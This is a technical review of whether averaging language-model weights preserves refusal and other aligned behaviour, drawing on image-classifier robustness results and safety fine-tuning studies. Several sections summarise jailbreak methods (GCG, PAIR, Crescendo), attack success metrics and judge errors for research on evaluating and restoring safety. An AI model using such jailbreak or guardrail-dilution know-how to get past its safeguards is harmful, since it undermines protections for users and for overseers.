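# Does averaging model weights make aligned behaviour more or less robust on unfamiliar inputs?

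## What is averaged, and what counts as robust aligned behaviour

Weight averaging combines two or more neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers inside them. It needs no data or further training, and researchers recommend it for different purposes. One is robustness, meaning steady performance on inputs unlike the training data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which made it more accurate on unfamiliar images. Another purpose is to restore some of the abilities that a language model tends to lose during alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) recommended averaging for this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*.

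These purposes may conflict when the behaviour to be kept robust comes from alignment training. Both image classifiers could already recognise images, but a language model that has only been pre-trained has not been trained to refuse. Averaging an aligned model with it might add breadth and leave refusal intact, or it might weaken refusal. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, recommend this kind of averaging but warn that it could "dilute or compromise the safety guardrails" that alignment put in place. The classifier result does not show whether that happens, or whether it happens sooner on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

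### How a language model gets its weights

The weights of a language model are the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. A fairly small model has several billion of them. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The result is the pre-trained base, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a request for help with a crime, the base may continue it with the help, a refusal or a list of similar requests, depending on what seems plausible.

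Alignment training changes those weights. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that Lin and colleagues mainly used, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them by how much people would like them, and the developers fine-tune the first model on the best-scoring answer before starting the next round. The result is the aligned model. The abilities it loses during this training are called the alignment tax, which Lin and colleagues measured on question answering, reading comprehension and translation.

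Many users then train the aligned model again, on medical dialogues or code for example, to produce a task fine-tune. This extra training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is harmful. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) try to restore the lost safety by averaging the task fine-tune with the aligned model it came from.

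### The formula

Let θ₀ stand for all the weights of the earlier model and θ₁ for all the weights of the later one. The averaged model has the weights

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where λ, the mixing coefficient, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the share of the model further along in training. The calculation runs separately for every weight. Suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the earlier model and 0.80 in the later one, and that λ is 0.25. The averaged weight is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.575. The same sum, repeated some billions of times with the same λ, gives the whole model.

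Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in λ puts the formula in another form:

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named the difference θ₁ − θ₀ a task vector. It is the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. In the example, the change is 0.30, and adding a quarter of it (0.075) to 0.50 again gives 0.575. Averaging therefore amounts to applying only part of the later training to the earlier model, even when that training was for alignment.

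Both models must have the same architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026) explain the need for a common ancestor in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The units inside a network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Networks trained from separate random starts are thus likely to hold similar features in different places, and averaging them blends unrelated parts. Fine-tuning from shared weights leaves each unit roughly where it was. It also tends to leave the models linearly mode connected, meaning that the loss (the error that training reduces) stays low on the straight line between their weights.

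Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour, even when the models share a common ancestor. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second will triple the input if the weights are 1 and 3, or 3 and 1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives 2 and 2, which quadruples the input. Language models have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so averaging the weights of a model that refuses and one that complies won't necessarily produce a model that refuses half the time.

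Experiments often use variants of the plain formula. Hu and colleagues ran their main tests with spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line, and used linear averaging as a check. Two other common methods, TIES and DARE, edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts between vectors, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

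### Which models stand at the two ends

Hu and colleagues average an aligned model with its pre-trained base. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to know what they do not know, uses their method as a comparison and states the convention that λ = 0 is the base and λ = 1 is the aligned model. Lowering λ from 1 undoes some of the alignment training, so the natural test is whether the averaged model refuses as reliably as the aligned one. Lin and colleagues use a similar average, but their earlier model has already had instruction tuning, so it may have picked up some aligned behaviour that a pure base lacks.

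Farn and colleagues average an aligned model (λ = 0) with a less safe version of it fine-tuned on a task (λ = 1). Hu and colleagues put the aligned model at λ = 1, so raising λ has opposite effects on safety in the two settings. The baseline for judging safety is also less obvious in Farn and colleagues' setting, because an average can be safer than the fine-tuned model and still less safe than the aligned model. A claim of improved safety therefore means little unless the baseline is specified.

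The term "base" adds to the confusion, because Farn and colleagues write θ_base for the aligned model. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and adds task vectors for skills such as mathematics to a model that has already had safety training. With a single unedited task vector, its formula is the same as Farn and colleagues', and the "base" model is the safe end of the line.

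Another operation averages several models trained from one starting point towards different alignment goals. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each model i receives a share wᵢ, and the average is the sum of the wᵢθᵢ. If the shares add up to one, this equals the starting model plus the same weighted sum of task vectors. No single λ describes such an average, and there is no single safe endpoint, since a model trained for honesty may have learned little about refusing harmful requests.

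| What is averaged | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model and pre-trained base | Pre-trained base | Aligned model | Recover what alignment cost |
| Aligned model and its task fine-tune | Aligned model | Task fine-tune | Recover safety lost in fine-tuning |
| Several models trained for alignment | No single λ | No single λ | Combine alignment goals |

### Refusal, honesty and calibration

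Refusal is hard to measure just by counting how often a model declines harmful requests, because a model may apologise and then supply the instructions, or sound willing and say nothing of use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each answer twice, from 0 to 2. One score records whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives practical help in carrying it out. An answer that condemns an act but explains how to do it scores low on acceptance and high on help.

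Measuring honesty requires comparing answers from the same model. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, made to get someone to accept it as true. They put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer about some fact, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory answer under pressure counts as a lie. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model can raise its honesty score by becoming vaguer.

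In this scheme, accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. The separation matters because averaging could change what a model knows, what it is willing to say, or both. Yang and colleagues use "honesty" more loosely to mean avoiding invented facts and misinformation, which a better-informed model can do without being any less willing to lie.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Hu and colleagues measure it with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4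 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may still lie when lying is rewarded, so good calibration does not imply honesty in the sense of Ren and colleagues.

### Inputs unlike those of alignment training

For image classifiers, Wortsman and colleagues distinguish natural shifts, such as sketches in place of photographs, from synthetic ones, such as images an adversary has altered to cause mistakes. They chose to study natural shifts. The distinction also applies to language models, whose unfamiliar inputs are more varied.

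An input can differ from the alignment data even when no adversary has studied the model. The mildest case is a harmful request on a topic, or in a wording, that the data did not cover. A request in another language differs more, particularly if most of the alignment examples were in English. Long conversations and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps, change the form of the interaction as well as its content. An attacker's success is also harder to define in agentic tasks. Maple and colleagues leave these tasks out of their benchmark and cite a test of web agents that separates diverting the agent from its task and getting it to complete the attacker's goal.

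Jailbreaks are prompts that an adversary builds to get past a model's refusals, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or encoding it. In a transferred attack, the adversary finds a jailbreak on one model and tries it on another. In an adaptive attack, the adversary searches for a jailbreak using the model being tested. Ma and colleagues use several such searches. GCG uses the model's gradients, which show how each change to the prompt would alter the output, to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and Crescendo escalates over several turns of conversation.

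An averaged model needs to be tested both with jailbreaks tuned to the aligned model and with jailbreaks tuned to the average itself. The first kind may fail merely because the weights have moved, and a fresh search might find a jailbreak that works. Resisting transferred jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Passing fixed-prompt tests, which give every model the same prepared harmful requests, is even weaker evidence if the requests are blunt, since alignment training probably covered those best. Farn and colleagues used fixed-prompt tests and left out jailbreaks, saying that they were studying safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning.

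### Attack success rate, judges and over-refusal

Most of these tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The term covers several calculations, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three: the average over repeated attempts at each request, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the share for which at least one variant of the attack succeeds. The choice of calculation can affect the rate more than any real difference between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

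Studies also disagree about when a harmful request has succeeded. Maple and colleagues found that success may mean that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, that it really tries to answer, or that its answer serves the harmful purpose. If averaging damages a model so that it rambles, the model could score badly on safety by the loosest definition and well by the strictest.

The decision usually falls to an automatic judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the mistakes enter the result. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

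(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate the share of harmless ones. Take two models that both answer harmfully half the time. A judge that flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one of them reports an ASR of 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the other, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the 14-point difference is entirely its own. Averaging can change a model's style along with its safety, so a judge's errors may vary with λ. Farn and colleagues rely on one classifier, WildGuard, and acknowledge that it can misjudge subtle cases. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only when two judges agree, which reduces false alarms and misses some real harm.

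A low ASR can also come from over-refusal, in which a model refuses safe prompts because they resemble unsafe ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how excessive safety training leads to this, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. At the extreme, Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", and a badly damaged average may come close to that. Ma and colleagues therefore report a model's abilities beside every safety figure. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a study of training models directly on written safety policies, goes further and gives separate scores for plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, over-refusal and general ability. Separate scores let a reader distinguish a model that has become harder to misuse from one that has only become less willing to answer.

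## Why averaging makes image classifiers more robust

The best-known evidence that averaging can make a model more robust is an image-classifier experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, who called their method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

### The WiSE-FT experiment

Wortsman and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and its training made the list for each image resemble the list for its caption. This lets CLIP sort images into categories without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP assigns the image to the category whose caption matches it best.

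The team then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and averaged the weights of the zero-shot model (λ = 0) and the fine-tuned one (λ = 1). They tested all three models on ImageNet and on five natural shifts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their main CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Average, λ = 0.5 | Fine-tuned |
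|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a reproduction of the ImageNet test set) | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network got wrong) | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

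Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered it by 4.8 points across the distribution shifts. The averaged model kept all of the ImageNet gain and was 3.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot model across the shifts.

This did not depend on finding exactly the right λ. Accuracy across the shifts peaked at 77.4% with λ = 0.35, and accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 87.1% with λ between 0.6 and 0.7. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend λ = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will face. But 0.5 is not always the best choice. BASIC-L, a similar model with a stronger zero-shot version, scored 84.1% across the shifts before fine-tuning, 83.4% with λ = 0.5, and 85.0% with λ between 0.1 and 0.2.

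The experiments also showed that a model can lose robustness with little change in its accuracy on an ordinary test. A tenfold change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, changed accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.3 points but changed accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points.

### Effective robustness

A model may do better on sketches simply because it is a better classifier all round. To separate this from robustness proper, Wortsman and colleagues used a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a comparison of 204 models. Among models with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on shifted images well. Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy a. Then

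effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet score about 50% on sketches. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 58% on sketches has an effective robustness of about 8 points. In the CLIP experiment, the averaged and fine-tuned models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, so nearly all of the 8.3-point gap between them under distribution shift is a difference in effective robustness.

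According to the 2020 paper, this measure alone does not show that a method is useful. The paper adds relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, and requires both measures to be positive. Otherwise a method could score well by lowering accuracy on familiar images more than on unfamiliar ones. The same could happen with refusal. A model that refuses 60% of familiar harmful requests and 58% of unfamiliar ones has a smaller gap than a model that refuses 98% and 85%, but it is less safe on both.

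### Why the average does better

The easiest case to explain is one in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Let g(x) be the features that the earlier layers compute from an image x, and W the weights of the last layer, so that the scores for the categories are g(x)ᵀW. Both models compute the same g(x), which gives

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − λ)W₀ + λW₁] = (1 − λ)g(x)ᵀW₀ + λg(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is an average of the two models' scores. In this case, averaging the weights gives exactly the same answers as ensembling, which runs both models and averages their outputs, but requires running only one model.

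Ensembling helps when the models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues counted how often only one of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models was right. This happened more often than it did for two last layers trained on different halves of ImageNet. They also measured each model's confidence by its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned model's margin was larger than the zero-shot model's on ImageNet but smaller under distribution shift.

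In a made-up example, the zero-shot model is given a sketch of a lemon and scores "lemon" at 6 and "tennis ball" at 2, while the fine-tuned model wrongly scores them at 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, which gives the right answer because the zero-shot model's margin of 4 outweighs the fine-tuned model's margin of 1. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model would more often have the larger margin. Averaging thus favours the better model for each kind of image without identifying the kind. In the experiment, when the two models disagreed, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often than the fine-tuned one on every shift except ImageNet-V2, the set closest to ImageNet.

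This explanation is incomplete, because the best results came from fine-tuning and averaging every layer. Averaging only the last layer gave 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% across the shifts, while averaging the whole network gave 86.8% and 76.9%. Once the earlier layers change, the two models no longer share g(x), so the equation above doesn't hold.

Wortsman and colleagues prove that averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs if the output f changes linearly with the weights along the line between the models, that is, if f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀). Putting the averaged weights into this formula gives f(θ₀) + λ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀). The same formula at θ₁ shows that ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) equals f(θ₁) − f(θ₀), so the output is (1 − λ)f(θ₀) + λf(θ₁). Fine-tuning may come close to this condition, but in practice the team saw differences between the two kinds of averaging.

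For the whole network, the evidence is mainly empirical. At every λ tested, the averaged model's accuracy was at least as high as a mix of the two models' accuracies in the same proportions. At λ = 0.5, that mix would be 71.0% across the shifts, and the averaged model reached 76.9%. The paper leaves open why accuracy stays so high along the line between the two models, and how errors on ImageNet relate to errors on shifted images.

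Another of their experiments suggests that the robustness comes from zero-shot CLIP and not from anything special about averaging weights. They averaged CLIP's outputs with those of EfficientNet-B6, a separately trained network with a different architecture. Accuracy across the shifts rose from 62.3% for EfficientNet alone to 75.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.5% to 86.2%.

### Model soups

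Some of the same researchers later averaged several fine-tuned models without including the zero-shot one. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes making such a model soup by fine-tuning one pre-trained model several times with different training settings, then averaging the weights of the resulting models. This also made classifiers more robust without adding computation at run time.

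The reason is partly different. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use a formula for the expected error of an average of M models on shifted data:

error ≈ bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + a locality term

Bias is the error in the models' typical prediction, and variance measures how much individual training runs vary around that prediction. Covariance measures how much the runs deviate from it together, and the locality term grows as the models' weights move apart. Averaging more models shrinks the variance term but doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

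Their results fit this account. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, and tested it on clipart, sketches and paintings. A single fine-tuned model scored 61.4%, a soup 65.0% and the zero-shot model 65.8%. When they fine-tuned on sketches and tested on the other styles, the scores were 63.0%, 67.0% and 72.8%. Every model in a soup has been fine-tuned, so the soup recovers only part of the robustness lost in fine-tuning. Averaging a soup equally with the zero-shot model scored 69.9% in the first test and 75.7% in the second, better than the zero-shot model in both.

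### Later tests of WiSE-FT

Work from 2026 repeats the basic pattern. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an equal average improved a model fine-tuned to recognise birds. On one measure, its score rose from 71.6 to 82.3 on held-out bird data and from 91.1 to 91.5 on the training task. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) also found gains from averaging on wildlife photographs taken over time, but these are an upper bound because the study used the settings that gave the best test results. Some apparent confirmations are not independent. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses WiSE-FT as a baseline but takes the main figures from the original WiSE-FT paper.

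The gains can also be much smaller. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, applied WiSE-FT to a smaller CLIP model. Across three natural shifts, the zero-shot model scored 55.6%, the fine-tuned model 56.0% and the averaged model 56.1%. On ImageNet, the averaged model was 4.7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model. Averaging did help on ImageNet-A, where it restored accuracy to 32.6% after fine-tuning had cut it from 32.7% to 22.5%.

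Results conflict on whether averaging helps when the zero-shot model is poor at the task. On iWildCam, a test of wildlife recognition with cameras in new places, Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored 15.5, the fine-tuned model 39.9 and an equal average of the two 46.1. On the same dataset, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did better without averaging. They used a smaller CLIP model and a different version of the score, which may account for the disagreement. Averaging can still help when the zero-shot model is weak, but the gain is less dependable.

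In speech recognition, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found that errors on the main held-out test rose steadily as the weights moved from the fine-tuned model towards the base. The paper also shows that the name WiSE-FT can mislead, because an earlier model with that label averaged two fine-tuned models and did not include the original base.

### Adversarial images

All of these gains are on natural shifts, which Wortsman and colleagues chose as "more representative of the real world when no active adversary is present". An adversary can use a classifier's gradients to find tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier mislabel it.

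WiSE-FT gave no protection against such changes, which neither of the models it averaged could resist. Chopra and colleagues let an automatic attack alter each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. On attacked ImageNet images, the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and their average all scored 0.00%. Models trained on adversarial images did better. One scored 26.8% under attack, but only 58.2% on clean images.

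Averaging gives better results when the models already resist attacks. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to withstand one kind of attack and briefly fine-tuned copies of it to withstand others. Each kind limited the change to an image differently, for instance by capping the change to any one pixel or the total change over all pixels. As the average shifted from one model towards another, resistance to the first model's attack usually fell and resistance to the second's rose. When the attacks were similar, some averages resisted an attack better than the model trained against it.

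On a set of small images, however, the best soup of three models withstood all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of images, against 47.2% for a model trained on all the attacks together. The shared starting model also had to be robust already, because brief adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary classifier did not work well. For natural shifts, the best mix depended on the test set. Soups chosen separately for each of eight test sets, using up to about 1,300 labelled images from each, averaged 64.2% accuracy, while the best single soup averaged 59.5%. A developer who does not know which inputs to expect cannot choose the mix this way.

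Models trained against different attacks may also be hard to combine. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, say that such models drift apart during training, which makes merging them unstable. They add a training penalty that keeps the models' outputs close together. Averaging outputs instead of weights avoids the problem. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one and reached 85.2% on clean images and 38.7% under attack. This requires running both models.

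### What carries over to language models

The image results suggest that averaging works best when the earlier model can already do the task and does it more robustly than the later one, when the two models make different mistakes, and when accuracy stays high on the line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues state that averaging with the pre-trained model is possible only if that model can do zero-shot classification. How far language models meet these conditions depends on which models are averaged and on the behaviour.

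Averaging an aligned model with its pre-trained base looks most like WiSE-FT, because one of the two models has had only pre-training. For refusal, however, the more capable model is the aligned one, whereas in WiSE-FT it was the pre-trained one, so the base can seldom correct the aligned model when it wrongly complies. The confidence effect that helped CLIP could even do harm here. On a harmful request unlike the alignment data, the aligned model may assign only a slightly higher probability to refusal while the base assigns a much higher probability to continuing the text, and the average would then lean towards the base. Averaging is more likely to help with knowledge and other abilities that the base had and alignment training eroded. Because the aligned model was trained from the base, loss is plausibly low along the line between their weights, but low loss on ordinary text does not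 show that the averaged model still refuses harmful requests.

Reward models are language models that score answers during preference training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), researchers moved their weights part of the way back to their pre-trained values. In one setting, keeping three-quarters of the training update helped somewhat, but keeping less substantially worsened scoring on both the training domain and new ones. The damage was greater in two other settings, one of which tested judgements of harmlessness. A plausible reason is that the pre-trained model had never learned to score answers, so it had no robust version of that skill to contribute.

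An aligned model and its later task fine-tune more closely resemble zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tune. The aligned model already refuses harmful requests and is usually the safer of the two, much as zero-shot CLIP was the more robust classifier. Models on the straight line between the two sets of weights are also likely to perform well if the fine-tuning was short. But the two models probably don't differ usefully in their mistakes. Training on medical dialogues is unlikely to teach a model to refuse harmful requests that the aligned model would have answered, so averaging may restore lost safety without exceeding the aligned model's own level. Croce and colleagues tested something similar with images. They fine-tuned a robust classifier for ordinary accuracy, averaged the weights of the two models, and found a smooth trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack.

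Averaging models trained for different alignment goals is more like making a model soup than using WiSE-FT. Each goal has at least one model trained for it, and models trained differently are likely to make different mistakes. But their goals can also conflict. A model trained for helpfulness may answer requests that one trained for harmlessness refuses, and the averaged model has to do one or the other. Starting from the same weights makes it more likely that performance stays good along the path between the models, though training towards different goals can move them apart, as Nguyen and colleagues report for robust classifiers. If all the models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak, the soup formula gives no reason to expect their average to resist it.

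## The case that averaging keeps aligned behaviour

Researchers who favour averaging usually start from the problem that fine-tuning an aligned model for a task can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Repeating the original safety training would help, but the companies that align models rarely release the data, and substitutes generated by other language models tend to be worse. However, the developer who did the fine-tuning still has the aligned model, whose weights contain the results of the original safety training. Averaging these with the fine-tuned weights could therefore restore much of the lost safety. Farn and colleagues make this argument and offer the most direct evidence for it.

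Other researchers average weights throughout fine-tuning, average a model from before RLHF with one from after it, or combine several models that have all had alignment training. How far each result supports the case depends on which models had the aligned behaviour before averaging, and on whether anyone tested the averaged model on unfamiliar inputs.

### Restoring refusal after task fine-tuning

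Task vectors show why this kind of averaging is promising. If θ_A is the aligned model's weights and τ is the task vector, meaning the later change to those weights, the averaged model is θ_A + λτ. For any λ, θ_A still contains everything that alignment training did to the weights. Lowering λ shrinks only τ, which did the damage.

Farn and colleagues tested the idea on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They used LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a low-rank change in each weight matrix. They ran every combination with three random seeds and report the mean.

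They then averaged each task fine-tune with its aligned parent, trying values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the value that scored best on held-out task data. They did not consider safety when choosing λ, so they could not have picked it to make the safety results look better. They tested safety with 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and 330 from HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories such as malware and fraud. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model answered harmfully, according to the classifier WildGuard.

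| Model and task | AdvBench: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged | HEx-PHI: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, reasoning | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Llama-3, medical | 0.00 | 30.06 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3, code | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Llama-3, tools | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 3.45 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
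| Gemma-2, medical | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-2, code | 0.58 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.00 | 5.76 | 3.03 |
| Gemma-2, tools | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5, reasoning | 0.38 | 2.44 | 1.03 | 9.09 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
| Qwen2.5, medical | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 9.09 | 12.42 | 11.11 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 9.09 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Qwen2.5, tools | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 9.09 | 8.08 | 9.39 |

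The averaged model had a lower attack success rate than the fine-tuned one in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The largest drop was on AdvBench after Llama-3's medical training, from 30.06% to 0.32%. The averaged model also matched doctors' reference answers slightly better than the fine-tuned one (0.5738 against 0.5711 on a similarity score). It had the higher task score in nine of the twelve combinations of model and task. On the reasoning task, Llama-3 scored 61.30% before fine-tuning, 67.84% after it and 69.23% after averaging.

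Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, did much worse than averaging. After reasoning training, Llama-3 had an AdvBench rate of 15.38% with weight decay and 16.79% with dropout, both higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging also reduced the loss of safety in other sizes of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, ranging from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and restored most of Llama-3's lost ability to follow detailed instructions.

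The result in 21 out of 24 cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the fine-tuned models had lost little safety. On AdvBench, a rate of 0.64% is about three requests out of 520, so small differences there mean little. Averaging also seldom restored all of the aligned model's safety. On HEx-PHI, the averaged model's rate was higher than the aligned model's in ten of the twelve combinations, as one would expect if averaging restores only what fine-tuning removed.

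Choosing λ by task score can also produce a less safe model. Farn and colleagues repeated the medical experiment on Llama-3 with DARE and SLERP, again picking λ on task data. The task scores (0.5758 and 0.5789) were slightly higher than with plain averaging, but the HEx-PHI rates were 23.41% and 24.26%, compared with 4.06% for plain averaging. A developer who looked only at the task score would therefore have chosen one of the much less safe models. The merging method may be responsible, or the task data may have favoured a λ closer to the fine-tuned model.

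The harmful instructions in these tests were all direct requests, with no jailbreaks, and the aligned models already refused most of them. The results are therefore good evidence that averaging restores refusals of direct requests, but they do not show whether it restores refusals of unfamiliar ones.

### Averaging while the model trains

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned models with jailbreak prompts. They argue that much of the safety loss from fine-tuning is avoidable and comes from poor training settings. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, attacks from AdvBench succeeded 15.96% of the time. Changing settings such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step reduced this to 4.62%.

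Their explanation is that an aligned model lies in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where it refuses reliably, and that large or erratic training steps push it out. They also added random noise to an aligned model's weights and found that refusal disappeared while general ability declined only slowly. If their explanation is right, anything that keeps the weights near those of the aligned model should help preserve refusal.

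To keep them near, Kim and colleagues use an exponential moving average, which they update at every training step:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the aligned model, and η sets how much weight it gives to its past values. With η = 0.25, the AdvBench rate fell to 2.70%, while the instruction-following score, out of ten, changed only from 4.46 to 4.33. With η = 0.4, the rate fell to zero, but the instruction-following score dropped to 3.29, so the model had also learned less.

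The jailbreak prompts came from an existing collection, WildJailbreak, so they were fixed rather than adapted to each model. Still, they resemble ordinary alignment data less than blunt requests do. The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning on Dolly. The last column is for A-GEM, which blocks training steps that would make the model worse on stored safety examples.

| Aligned model before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better settings | Moving average | A-GEM |
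|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% | 43.90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 83.10% | 66.70% | 70.55% | 54.45% |
| Phi-3 | 79.95% | 65.65% | 49.35% | 49.45% |

The moving average reduced the jailbreak success rate in all three models, by between 13 and 31 percentage points. On harmless prompts from the same collection, the score barely changed for Llama-2 (80.48 to 80.00) and Qwen2.5 (88.57 to 87.62) and fell by about four points for Phi-3, so over-refusal does not explain much of the reduction. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also rose, from 32.58 to 49.35 for Llama-2.

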